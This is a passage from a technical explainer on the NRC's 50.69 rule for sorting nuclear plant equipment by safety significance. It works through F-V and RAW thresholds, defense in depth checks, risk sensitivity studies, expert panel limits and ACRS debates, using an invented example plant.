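| **Threshold** | **0.005** | **2** | **20** |

Valve A is significant on two of the three measures. None of its failure modes reaches an F-V of 0.005 alone, but their sum does, even without the common-cause events, because the valve's own three modes add up to 0.0055. Its individual RAW is below the threshold because losing valve A alone would raise risk by only 70 percent. Losing all three valves would multiply risk by 54, which makes valves B and C significant too.

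The analysts also record which failures produced the result. For valve A, the main one is failure to open, so maintenance staff know to protect its ability to open.

In the invented plant, the pumps and valve V are significant on every measure that applies to them. Valve S falls below the thresholds, but its backup is significant because its RAW is 5.2. If both are safety-related, the backup keeps its special treatment and valve S may lose it, even though the backup is more reliable.

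Some components can also start an accident. Where the PRA's importance figures don't include this, the analysts look for complicated initiating events, which shut down the reactor and impair a key safety function. The loss of all feedwater is one example. A component that can directly cause such an event is provisionally significant if the event has an F-V above 0.005.

PRA software discards very rare cut sets to keep the calculation manageable, which can drop a component from the results. In the invented plant, a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ a year would remove the only cut set that contains valve S and its backup. The backup's RAW would then appear to be 1 instead of 5.2. NEI recommends a cut-off five orders of magnitude below the plant's CDF, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ a year in this case. It also says the calculation should identify every function with a RAW above 2.

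If a component stays below the thresholds, the analysts recalculate its importance several times under different assumptions. They raise all the human error probabilities to the 95th percentile of their estimated range, then lower them to the 5th. They do the same with the common-cause probabilities, and they also set maintenance downtime to zero. Lowering a probability can reveal the importance of equipment that was masked by a large contribution to risk from another source. If the operators in the invented plant failed with probability 0.002 instead of 0.01, the RAW of valve S would rise from 1.4 to 1.8, still below the threshold of 2.

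The NRC expects owners to add recalculations for any doubtful modelling choices that peer reviewers or their own assessment identified. An item that crosses a threshold only in one of these recalculations does not automatically become significant, but the panel must consider the result. If a safety-related item ranks low throughout, the analysts have to explain why, for instance that other equipment can do the same job or that the plant rarely needs it.

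### Pipes, tanks and other pressure-holding parts

PRAs are less suited to parts such as pipes and tanks, which do their job by staying intact. For these parts, and for the casings of pumps and valves, NEI refers owners to a method published by ASME, Code Case N-660. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025), trial applications of this method rated almost all such equipment as significant, which would leave owners few requirements to relax. Every owner that has applied to use 50.69 has instead relied on a modified version. The NRC first approved that version in 2009 for Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, and accepted it in 2014 for the Vogtle plant's use of 50.69.

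The modified method assumes that the pipe breaks and rates the pipe by the probability that the break would lead to core damage or a large early release. It also takes defense in depth into account. It ignores how often such breaks happen, because inspection and repair rules affect that frequency. A change in treatment therefore cannot change the rating, which avoids the weakness of F-V that valve V illustrated.

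The Electric Power Research Institute submitted a newer method in August 2023, and the NRC issued its evaluation in July 2025. The method has twelve criteria for significance, and only one uses numerical results from the plant's own PRA. Most of the others describe kinds of equipment that are always significant in a given type of plant. Before using the method, an owner must have sound programmes against corrosion and erosion and must evaluate the plant's protection against internal floods. These preconditions matter more than in the Arkansas method because the risk criteria are less conservative.

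### Fire, earthquakes, other hazards and shutdown

The analysts repeat the assessment for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards such as tornadoes and floods, and periods when the reactor is shut down. NEI keeps these assessments separate because estimates for external hazards and shutdown tend to be more pessimistic than those for internal events, and combining them could mask a component's importance.

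Only the internal events assessment requires a PRA. For the other hazards, an owner without one can use a cruder screen.

| Source of risk | Method without a PRA | Equipment that is significant under that method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal events | None allowed | |
| Fire | Fire-Induced Vulnerability Evaluation | Everything needed to keep fire risk low |
| Earthquake | Seismic margin analysis | Everything that supports the analysed routes to safe shutdown |
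| Other external hazards | Screening study | Everything needed to protect against the hazard |
| Shutdown | Shutdown safety plan | The main system and first alternative for each key safety function, and anything whose failure could start a shutdown accident |

The fire screen sorts fire scenarios into those that need further attention and those that analysts can set aside as minor. A component is significant if it helps control a scenario that needs further attention. It is also significant if a minor scenario would no longer be minor when analysts reassess it without counting on the component. The screen for other external hazards works the same way.

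These screens don't consider how reliable the equipment is or how many alternatives exist, so they keep more equipment in the significant classes. The NRC accepts them because this prevents owners from relaxing requirements on any equipment the screens rely on. When the NRC wrote Regulatory Guide 1.201, it had endorsed PRA standards only for internal events at full power, so owners had to justify their other analyses individually. It also planned to write each plant's methods into a license condition. An owner who later replaces a seismic margin analysis with a seismic PRA then needs another license amendment.

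If a plant has a PRA for a hazard, analysts apply the same F-V and RAW thresholds and add some hazard-specific recalculations. For fires, they assume nobody puts the fire out by hand. For earthquakes, they assume equipment in the same area responds to the shaking in the same way, which makes simultaneous failures more likely. If a hazard's CDF is less than 1 percent of the CDF from internal events, the equipment in that PRA is ranked low for that hazard.

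Seismic analysts often leave very sturdy equipment out of their model because it is unlikely to fail. The seismic results depend on that sturdiness, so NEI wants owners to preserve it whatever class the equipment is assigned to.

An item may be significant for one hazard that contributes little to the plant's total risk. To show the overall picture, the analysts weight each importance figure by the hazard's CDF:

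Integrated F-V = sum of (F-V for each hazard × CDF from that hazard) ÷ total CDF

Integrated RAW = 1 + sum of ((RAW for each hazard − 1) × CDF from that hazard) ÷ total CDF

The same formulas apply to LERF. Suppose a component has an F-V of 0.001 and a RAW of 1.2 for internal events, which contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year to CDF. For fires, its F-V is 0.02 and its RAW is 6, both above the thresholds.

| CDF from fires | Integrated F-V | Integrated RAW | Overall result |
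| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0019 | 1.4 | Low |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0105 | 3.6 | Significant |

The component's role in a fire is the same in both rows, but in the first row fires cause only about 5 percent of the plant's risk. The integrated figure cannot exceed the component's highest figure for a single hazard, so it can only help an item qualify as low. Masking can also return here, for instance if analysts overstated earthquake risk.

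### The defense in depth check

A low importance figure can depend on a probability estimate that turns out to be wrong. Safety-related equipment that is rated low in the numerical screen therefore gets a second check, which counts the remaining means of protection without considering how reliable each is calculated to be.

For each design basis event that requires the component, the analysts count the systems and trains that could prevent core damage without it or any identical low-significance components in the same system. NEI asks for more protection against frequent events than against rare ones. The table gives the minimum protection that must remain for the component to keep its low-significance rating.

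| Expected frequency of the event | Examples | Protection that must remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 10 years or more often | Reactor trip, loss of the steam condenser | Three diverse trains, or two redundant systems |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Loss of offsite power, relief valve stuck open | One train and one redundant system |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Ruptured steam generator tube, loss of one safety-related direct-current supply | Two diverse trains |
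| Less than once in 1,000 years | Major break in a coolant pipe | One redundant automatic system |

NEI uses the core spray pumps as an example and assumes their risk figures are low. After a large pipe break, low-pressure coolant injection can also supply water. This system starts automatically and has at least two trains, so the plant meets the requirement in the bottom row.

A reactor trip is far more common and requires more ways to cool the core. The plant can use high-pressure coolant injection, a separate core isolation cooling system, main feedwater or condensate. It can also open valves to lower the pressure and then use low-pressure injection. Together, these options exceed the requirement.

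If a relief valve sticks open, low-pressure injection with automatic pressure relief counts as the redundant system, and high-pressure injection backed by the control rod drives' cooling water counts as the additional train. If one direct-current supply is lost, the plant still has one train of low-pressure injection and either high-pressure injection or core isolation cooling. The pumps therefore meet all four requirements and remain classified as low safety significance. The NRC did not endorse this example for every plant, so each owner has to check which systems its reactor has.

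The defense in depth check gives credit to other systems regardless of their own class. An owner could therefore use low-pressure injection to justify a low rating for core spray, and later use core spray to justify a low rating for low-pressure injection. NEI's guidance partly guards against this by requiring an owner who sorts systems over several years to check whether each new sorting changes the defense in depth reasoning behind earlier ones. The risk sensitivity study also raises the failure probabilities of both systems together.

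Equipment that protects the containment faces a separate set of questions. A component is significant if the answer to any of these is yes:

- Could it cause a leak of reactor coolant through a connected system outside the containment, or do a significant amount to limit one?
- Can it isolate a steam generator after a tube rupture?
- Does it help to close an opening wider than two inches that connects directly to the containment atmosphere, or one wider than three-eighths of an inch that is part of the reactor coolant boundary? (Openings that are locked closed, or that operators can open only on the spot, don't count.)
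- Does it support the devices that burn off hydrogen in certain containment designs?
- Is it the only means of keeping the containment intact in the long term after core damage?

The NRC added that the openings include electrical penetrations, air locks and equipment hatches as well as pipes. It also warned owners not to confuse these size limits with the one-inch limit for leak tests, which doesn't determine an item's class.

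### The risk sensitivity study

After these checks, the analysts rate the system's functions. If one component is significant, the function it supports becomes significant, and so at first does every other component that the function needs. For example, if valve A belonged to core spray, water delivery would become a significant function, and the pumps would at first be rated significant too, even though they had passed the checks on their own.

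The sensitivity study then tests the combined effect of relaxing treatment for many components. The analysts multiply all the failure probabilities of low-significance equipment in the PRA, including those for common-cause failure, by the same factor. NEI suggests 3 to 5. They do this for each system as they sort it, and again for all the systems sorted so far.

The resulting increase in risk must be small by the limits in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, its general guide to using risk assessment in decisions about a plant. For the invented plant, the limit on the increase in CDF is 10⁻⁵ a year. If the increase is too large, the analysts can lower the F-V threshold, for example to 0.0025, and sort the equipment again.

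In the invented plant, valve S is the only low-significance component. Raising its failure probability by a factor of 5 adds a negligible 4 × 10⁻⁹ a year to CDF. For comparison, suppose the owner had mistakenly put both pumps in RISC-3.

| Frequency per year | Original | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pumps fail separately | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Common cause disables both pumps | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
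| Events J and K | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total CDF | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Increase | | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ |

Raising the failure probability of two separate pumps by a factor of 5 makes it 25 times as likely that both fail, which no calculation for a single pump would show. The resulting increase in risk exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁵, so the study would reveal the mistake. With a factor of 3, the increase stays within the limit, although the plant's risk more than triples. In this plant, the importance thresholds are a much stricter test than the sensitivity study.

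In effect, the factor sets how far reliability may fall before the sorting is no longer valid. It does not estimate the actual loss, which NEI expects to be little or none. NEI tells owners to choose a factor that keeps the increase within the limits and corresponds to a loss their monitoring could detect. An owner who chooses 3 leaves less room for deterioration than one who chooses 5, and has to detect it sooner.

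The study excludes hazards that have no PRA. NEI considers this acceptable because all equipment that the cruder screens rely on stays classified as safety-significant and keeps its treatment.

The study also has a gap that industry commenters had pointed out in PRAs, which rarely include failures with a common cause across systems. NEI argued that the contribution of these failures is negligible, since different systems have different designs and operate in different conditions. The NRC told owners not to rely on that argument when they decide how to treat equipment. Plants have kept such failures rare partly through programmes such as those for pipe erosion and motor-operated valves, and the study cannot show what happens if an owner weakens those programmes.

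The agency thought that only a fault that develops quickly or stays hidden could have a large effect, because there would be few chances to find it early. Standby equipment can have hidden faults because it rarely operates. An owner can deal with this by monitoring failures across the plant, or by identifying and keeping the parts of the existing treatment that prevent the fault.

### What the expert panel can change

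The panel needs at least five members, who together must cover plant operations, design engineering, system engineering, safety analysis and PRA. One person may cover several fields, although NEI warns against relying too much on any one member. The members receive training in the plant's PRA and its limitations. They try to reach a consensus, and they document disagreements, but a simple majority can decide.

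The panel can move any item up to a significant class but can move one down only in limited cases.

| Finding before the panel meets | Can the panel rate the item low? |
| --- | --- |
| Significant in the internal events PRA | No |
| Significant under a cruder screen for another hazard | No |
| Significant in the defense in depth check | No |
| Significant in the PRA for another hazard and in the integrated figures | No |
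| Significant in the PRA for another hazard but not in the integrated figures | Yes, if the other evidence supports it |
| Significant only in a recalculation, such as the one with higher human error probabilities | Yes, if the other evidence supports it |
| Low in every assessment | Yes, but the panel may raise it |

If the panel thinks the analysts have misunderstood an item, it can send the item back for a new evaluation. That may produce a lower rating, but the panel can't lower the rating by vote. The table also gives owners a reason to develop more PRAs. Suppose an item matters only in earthquakes, and earthquakes contribute little to the plant's risk. An owner with a seismic PRA can ask the panel to rate the item low, but an owner with only a seismic margin analysis can't.

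For safety-related items that have come out low, the panel looks for roles that the PRA may have missed. Its members consider whether the item's failure could:

- cause an accident that the PRA left out as too rare;
- open a leak in the reactor coolant boundary too large for the normal water supply to replace;
- disable a basic safety function, directly or through an effect on nearby equipment;
- prevent a safe shutdown or make one hard to maintain;
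- release enough radioactive material to require protective action offsite.

The members also check whether the emergency procedures rely on the item as the only way to perform a necessary action. They can find instruments this way that the PRA does not model, such as a gauge that operators need to decide what to do. The core spray pumps would pass this check if the procedures listed them as one of several ways to supply water.

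NEI limited this review to active equipment, but the NRC extended it to pipes and other passive parts. NEI had assumed that a panel would already have reviewed those parts under the ASME method, but that panel can consist of different people.

NEI does not ask for a separate review of safety margins. It reasons that the design margins remain because the owner changes only the treatment of low-significance equipment. But a replacement bought with less quality control could fall short of the design without anyone noticing, so this reasoning depends on how well the owner tests RISC-3 equipment.

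Once the panel has approved the functions, an owner can examine a significant function in more detail to find parts it doesn't need, such as a valve locked in the correct position or a drain line too small to divert much water. If the PRA models any of these parts, the analysts repeat the sensitivity study. The panel then meets again to approve the lower ratings. Owners can skip this work if it would cost more than they expect to save.

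### Monitoring and updating the results

After the sorting, the owner tracks failures of RISC-3 equipment in groups of the same type, such as all motor-operated valves in the plant. If a group has more than twice the expected number of failures, NEI wants the owner to investigate. This threshold is below the 3- to 5-fold increase in failure rates assumed in the sensitivity study, so the owner should have time to act before failures exceed what the study assumed.

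The NRC doubted that this would work for equipment with very low failure rates. For example, suppose a plant has 50 valves like valve S in RISC-3 and tests each one four times between reviews. If the probability of failure is 0.001 per test, the plant would expect 0.2 failures. A single failure would be five times the expected number, even if the valves were no more likely to fail than before. If they had become five times as likely to fail, the plant would expect one failure but would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

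The NRC also objected to NEI's definition of common-cause failure, which covers only failures that happen together or within a short time. Two valves with the same defect may fail in tests months apart, and the NRC wants the owner to use its corrective action programme to identify the shared cause.

The thresholds can mislead when a plant periodically reviews its sorting, because F-V and RAW are relative to the plant's total risk. Suppose a component has an F-V of 0.004 in a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵ a year. If the owner halves the CDF by improving unrelated equipment, the component's F-V rises to 0.008, above the threshold, although its failures still contribute 4 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

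NEI therefore has analysts also compare absolute importance, which is CDF multiplied by either F-V or RAW minus 1. An item rated low becomes significant only if its relative importance crosses a threshold and its absolute importance has risen. A significant item becomes low only if both have fallen. The panel makes the final decision in each case.

### The status of Regulatory Guide 1.201

The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.201 for trial use and intended to revise it after the first plants had used the method. One of its conditions is that plants follow every part of the guideline, because the sensitivity study is meaningful only if the earlier steps selected the right equipment and later monitoring keeps the study's assumptions valid.

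The NRC's online list of guides for power plants, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still showed the May 2006 revision as of February 2026. The staff reviewed the guide in 2015 and again in June 2025, and both times identified issues for future consideration. The list does not describe these issues, which are detailed in separate staff memoranda. The agency has dealt with at least one weakness of the original procedure, the rating of pipes and tanks, through separate approvals. In its July 2025 evaluation of the newer method for those parts, it still cited the 2006 guide as part of the framework for reviewing applications.

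## Mathematical analysis of the thresholds

The procedure rates a component significant if its F-V exceeds 0.005 or its RAW exceeds 2. Both figures depend on the component's failure probability p, so a limit on one affects the other. As before, CDF equals a × p + b, where a × p collects the cut sets that contain the component. The cut-offs then become two limits:

- An F-V of 0.005 or less means that a × p is at most 0.5 percent of CDF.
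- A RAW of 2 or less means that a × (1 − p) is at most equal to CDF.

The same algebra applies to LERF.

### Where the two cut-offs meet

Putting RAW = 2 and F-V = 0.005 into the formula RAW = 1 + F-V × (1 − p) ÷ p gives p = 0.005 ÷ 1.005, or about one failure in 200 demands. A component that fails less often than this reaches the RAW limit first, and one that fails more often reaches the F-V limit first.

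| Failure probability | Highest F-V that passes | Highest RAW that passes | Deciding cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | RAW |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 | RAW |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.0 | Both |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.2 | F-V |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.05 | F-V |

In the invented plant, valve S and its backup both have an F-V of 0.0004. That value passes for valve S, which has a failure probability of 0.001, but not for the backup, which has a failure probability of 0.0001.

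For reliable equipment, the RAW cut-off also solves the problem with valve V, an important valve that looked unimportant because of its excellent record. The quantity a depends on the initiating events and the other equipment, so maintaining a valve better barely changes its RAW.

Less reliable equipment doesn't have this protection. Suppose a pump fails with probability 0.02 and has an F-V of 0.008 and a RAW of 1.4. Special treatment then halves its failure probability, which lowers its F-V to 0.004. The pump now qualifies as low in safety significance, and the owner may drop the treatment that lowered its F-V. One such mistake does little harm, because returning to the old failure probability would raise CDF by only 0.4 percent.

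Pessimistic estimates have the opposite effect. Analysts sometimes add a last-resort action to a PRA, such as refilling a water tank after a steam generator tube rupture, and give it a deliberately high failure probability, which inflates the F-V of the equipment involved. A draft of the NEI guideline let the expert panel lower ratings inflated this way. Doug True, an ERIN Engineering consultant who advised NEI, defended the exception before the ACRS's risk assessment subcommittee in February 2002 (NRC transcript, *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, 2002). Under the 2005 guideline the panel can't lower any rating that comes from the internal events PRA, so an owner who wants a lower rating has to replace the pessimistic number with a better estimate.

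A common-cause event with a failure probability of about 0.00026 reaches the RAW cut-off of 20 and the F-V cut-off of 0.005 together. That probability is roughly one-twentieth of the crossover for single components, so the two RAW cut-offs would be about equally strict relative to F-V if one in twenty of a component's failures came from a common cause.

### The effect of less reliable equipment

Multiplying a component's failure probability by k raises CDF by a fraction (k − 1) × F-V. At an F-V of 0.005, the rise is 1 percent when k is 3 and 2 percent when k is 5. For a component with a failure probability of 0.001, the RAW cut-off limits the rise to about 0.2 percent when k is 3 and 0.4 percent when k is 5.

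A single wrong rating therefore matters little, but an owner may relax treatment for hundreds of components. The next table shows how many components could have an F-V of exactly 0.005 before they used up the permitted increase in CDF, assuming no two share a cut set.

| Plant's CDF per year | Permitted increase | Components at a factor of 3 | Components at a factor of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
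| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 50 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 5 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |

Most real components would fall well below the cut-off, so a real plant could relax the requirements on more of them than this. Still, the importance cut-offs alone don't guarantee a small increase in risk at a plant with a high core damage frequency (CDF).

Southern California Edison ran into this problem before 50.69 existed. The company wanted to test its less important pumps and valves less often, and chose them using the F-V cut-off of 0.005 from an ASME code case. Parvis Moieni, who worked on the project, told the subcommittee that the resulting increases in CDF and LERF were too large. The company lowered the cut-off to 0.001 and sorted again, which moved some of the pumps and valves back into the significant group.

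### Low-significance equipment in the same cut set

The table above leaves out the group effect that the two pumps in the invented plant illustrated. If a cut set contains m low-significance components, its frequency rises by a factor of k^m, which is 9 when k is 3 and m is 2.

A hypothetical plant has a core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁵ a year. Cut sets with one low-significance component account for 10 percent of the risk, and cut sets with two account for 2 percent.

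| Frequency per year | Original | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No low-significance component | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One low-significance component | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two low-significance components | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total CDF | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.88 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Increase | | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

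The F-V values of the low-significance components add up to 14 percent, because each cut set that contains two of them is counted twice. Twenty-eight components with an F-V of 0.005 each would give the same total, and all of them would pass. Adding up the components' separate effects at a factor of 3 gives an increase of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, about a fifth less than the true figure. At a factor of 5, it gives 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, against a true increase of 8.8 × 10⁻⁶.

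The risk sensitivity study multiplies all the failure probabilities by the same factor at once, so it gives the true increase in risk. In this case the factor is at most 5 and the increase stays within the limit of 10⁻⁵, which it would reach at a factor of about 5.4. George Apostolakis, who chaired the subcommittee, pointed out in 2002 that the South Texas plant had used a factor of 10 while the industry was proposing 2 to 5. At a factor of 10, the increase would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost three times the limit.

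The choice of factor therefore affects which plants pass. In a March 2002 letter, the ACRS called the justification for a factor of 5 weak and asked for a better one, as Apostolakis recalled in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability, & Probabilistic Risk Assessment Subcommittee Meeting* (2004). The final guideline instead ties the factor to what the owner's monitoring could detect.

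Some experts thought the study was too pessimistic. Stephen Rosen, a committee member who had served on the expert panel at South Texas, said in 2002 that he could not imagine anything that would degrade all the low-significance equipment at once, and True agreed. True still wanted the study because importance measures for single components cannot be used to judge a group. Thomas Kress, another member, suggested treating the group as analysts treat a common-cause failure, by assuming that one component degrades and then estimating how likely the others are to degrade with it.

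Kress's suggestion would address a weakness in the study, which assumes that component failures remain independent. Suppose two valves in different systems back each other up. Each fails with probability 0.01, and the cut set containing both failures accounts for 0.4 percent of the plant's risk. Each valve has an F-V of 0.004 and a RAW of 1.4, so both pass, although CDF would be 41 times as high if both were certain to fail.

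If the valves belonged to the same system, the PRA would probably include a common-cause event. Even if only one in twenty of their failures had a common cause, the event would add about 2 percent to CDF, and both valves would be significant. PRAs rarely include such an event for valves in different systems.

Now suppose that the owner buys both valves from a cheaper supplier, and that a shared defect disables both with probability 0.005.

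| | Before | After | In the sensitivity study, factor of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that one given valve fails | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Probability that both fail | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 |

The chance that both valves fail becomes 51 times as high, twice what the study allowed for, but each valve fails only 50 percent more often, less than the doubling at which NEI wants the owner to investigate. The study therefore gives an upper limit on the effect of independent deterioration but not of a shared defect. This pair would add about 20 percent to CDF, and the owner would be unlikely to notice from failure counts alone.

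The study also covers only equipment modelled in the PRA, as True confirmed in 2004. A component that isn't modelled gets the rating of the function it supports, which True said tends to put more components in the significant classes.

### Where 0.005 and 2 came from

NEI took both cut-offs from earlier applications, and no one at the 2002 meeting offered a derivation. When Apostolakis asked how anyone knew the screening was conservative, True asked in return how anyone knew that 2 and 0.005 were the right thresholds. Rosen thought the thresholds were so strict that the question hardly mattered. He called them "extraordinarily timid" because a component of no importance has a RAW of 1, so the cut-off could not go much lower than 2.

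Rosen's argument works well for RAW at a plant with a low CDF. It is weaker for F-V, because in the Southern California Edison case the cut-off had to be five times lower to keep the risk increase small.

Gareth Parry of the NRC staff defended the cut-offs differently. He said they are only screens, and the final test is the absolute increase in CDF and LERF. If the screens rate too much equipment as low in safety significance, the owner will fail that test and have to reclassify. On this view, 0.005 and 2 need no derivation of their own, but the justification then depends mostly on the sensitivity study, including its assumption of independence.

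Apostolakis was unhappy with how often he had heard that something did not matter. He did not expect the method to fail, and said he thought uncertainty in the inputs probably made little difference, but he wanted someone to demonstrate it once, in a short study, so that the public would not have to take it on trust.

### Uncertain failure probabilities

Owners normally calculate F-V and RAW from a single best estimate of each failure probability. Apostolakis wanted analysts to carry the uncertainty in those estimates through the calculation, which standard PRA software could already do. They could then say how likely it was that a component's F-V was above 0.005.

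For a rough estimate, suppose that the component's own failure probability is the only uncertain number, that it has a lognormal distribution, and that the analysts use the mean. The error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median.

| F-V calculated from the mean | Chance that F-V exceeds 0.005, error factor 3 | Chance that F-V exceeds 0.005, error factor 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | Less than 0.1% | 1% |
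| 0.002 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.004 | 25% | 20% |

Components far below the cut-off are safe from this error even when the data are poor. Those just below it may well be on the wrong side. (The chance in the bottom row falls as the uncertainty grows because a few very high values pull the mean of a wide lognormal distribution far above its median.)

Uncertainty affects RAW differently. A component's own failure probability hardly affects its RAW, which depends mostly on what else has to fail. In the invented plant, valve S could fail ten times as often and still fall below both thresholds, with an F-V of 0.0041 and a RAW of 1.4. But if its backup failed three times as often, the RAW of valve S would rise to about 2.2 and the valve would be significant. An owner checking whether valve S is in the right class should therefore check the data for the backup.

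The routine recalculations don't do this, because they change human error and common-cause probabilities and maintenance downtime. Raising every failure probability to its 95th percentile wouldn't help much either, and Apostolakis said that kind of exercise doesn't deserve to be called a sensitivity study. If every cut set contains the same number of failures and all the probabilities triple, each F-V stays the same and each RAW moves closer to 1. A component with a RAW of 2.5 would drop to about 1.5 and look less important.

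Apostolakis thought sensitivity studies should examine uncertain modelling choices, such as how a PRA treats a loss of room cooling or the time operators have to act. True said he used them this way with peer review findings. The ACRS's March 2002 letter recommended a proper uncertainty analysis wherever possible.

Bob Lutz of Westinghouse described to the subcommittee a full uncertainty analysis for the AP600, a reactor design that the company had submitted to the NRC. The 5th and 95th percentiles of CDF and LERF were within about a factor of 3 of the mean. When Westinghouse recalculated importance at those percentiles, no component with a RAW near 1 became significant. This is reassuring and agrees with the top row of the table, but Lutz's summary concerned a single design and did not cover components just below a cut-off, where errors are most likely.

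Apostolakis also cited a 1996 paper in which Modarres and Agrawal calculated distributions for both importance measures, and *Use of Importance Measures in Risk-Informed Regulatory Applications* (1998) by Cheok, Parry and Sherry, two of whom were in the room. He recalled that the 1998 paper contained some evidence that uncertainty had to be very large to change the ratings of many components. William Shack, another member, remembered that single estimates in that paper came close to the means. Apostolakis also took the paper as a warning against applying the same relative cut-offs to every plant.

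NEI does not use F-V and RAW with the simplified fire screen at all, because the screen's scenarios vary in realism.

### Relative thresholds and plants of different risk

Because both measures are relative to a plant's CDF, the same cut-off allows more risk at a more dangerous plant.

| Plant's CDF per year | Contribution of a component with an F-V of 0.005 | Increase from losing a component with a RAW of 2 | F-V of a component that contributes 10⁻⁶ |
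| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |

Kress objected in 2002 that this was unfair to good plants, whose owners have to keep special treatment on equipment that adds almost no risk in absolute terms. He wanted each plant to have its own thresholds, based on the effect on CDF and on a consistent level of confidence. Apostolakis suggested a modified RAW in which the numerator is still the CDF with the component failed, but the denominator is a fixed goal, perhaps 10⁻⁴ a year, instead of the plant's own CDF.

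The invented plant shows what this would do.

| Item | Ordinary RAW | CDF with the item failed, divided by 10⁻⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valve V | 417 | 10 |
| Common cause, pumps A and B | 417 | 10 |
| Pump A (own failure) | 9.2 | 0.22 |
| Backup to S | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| Valve S | 1.4 | 0.03 |

If the cut-offs stayed at 2 and 20, only valve V would be significant on this measure. The F-V cut-off would still keep the pumps in the significant group, but an owner who replaced both relative measures with fixed limits of this kind could put both pumps in RISC-3. CDF would then rise more than sixfold in the sensitivity study at a factor of 5, as calculated earlier. Fixed limits suit good plants because they let owners use up more of the existing safety margin.

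Parry replied to Kress that NRC guidance already suggested changing the cut-offs from plant to plant, but that doing so made little difference given the final test on CDF and LERF. Kress answered that the test could only confirm that the chosen cut-offs had done no harm. The owner of a good plant might have been able to relax requirements on much more equipment, he said, and Parry agreed.

For plants with a higher CDF, Parry's point depends on the fixed allowance. At a CDF of 10⁻⁴, the allowance is only 10 percent of the CDF, so the sensitivity study becomes the stricter test and partly corrects the loose cut-offs. At a very safe plant, the cut-offs are stricter, and the owner keeps treatment that may not be necessary. Combining relative cut-offs with an absolute final test therefore errs towards caution for both kinds of plant.

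### Fixed targets for new reactor designs

The subcommittee also questioned whether CDF and LERF were the right totals. Apostolakis and Kress noted that some equipment prevents minor radioactive releases but plays no part in severe accidents, so it would have low importance on both measures. Bill Burchill of the power company Exelon replied that safety-related equipment moved to RISC-3 would still have to be able to do its job. But Kress was concerned about equipment that the old rules had also missed, because it could not be identified from either the safety-related label or the importance figures.

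A later method for reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant deals with this by considering accidents of every size. *SSC Safety Classification and Performance Requirements for Advanced Non-LWRs* (Redd, Fleming and Afzali, 2018) describes the method, which comes from the Licensing Modernization Project, sponsored by the industry and the US Department of Energy to help the NRC write guidance. Analysts estimate the yearly frequency and radiation dose of each event sequence. They compare each sequence with a fixed target that allows high doses only at low frequencies, and compare the plant's total risk with separate fixed limits.

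A component is risk-significant if the plant needs it to keep at least one sequence within the target, or if it contributes significantly to one of the cumulative limits. The paper explains the logic without giving numerical cut-offs.

The paper's simplest example has three pieces of equipment. Failure of the third starts an event, after which the first should prevent fuel damage and the second should limit any release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the event happens 0.01 times a year, the first item fails with probability 0.01, and the second fails with probability 0.05.

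| Outcome | Frequency per year | Frequency if the second item always fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel damage with a limited release | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| Fuel damage with a large release | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

If the target is at most 10⁻⁵ large releases a year, the plant needs the second item to meet it, so the item is risk-significant. A pessimistic flood estimate elsewhere in the model could not mask the item's significance, because the calculation doesn't divide by the plant's total risk.

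The project also changes what the safety-related label means. The designer examines the sequences that could exceed the dose limits, rather than starting from the old list of accidents, and classifies as safety-related one set of equipment that can perform each required safety function. Other equipment receives special treatment if it is risk-significant or needed for defense in depth. The rest receives no special treatment, so there is no counterpart to RISC-3.

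### Fixed limits for pipes and tanks

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) brought fixed limits into 50.69 itself with its newer method for pressure-holding parts such as pipes and tanks, described in report 3002025288. The older Arkansas method ignores how often pipes break. It rates a pipe significant if the probability that a break leads to core damage, called the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), is above 10⁻⁴.

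EPRI's original version did account for break frequency. A part was significant if it contributed more than 10⁻⁶ a year to CDF. Between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, its rating depended on a sliding scale of consequences. Below 10⁻⁸, consequences did not matter.

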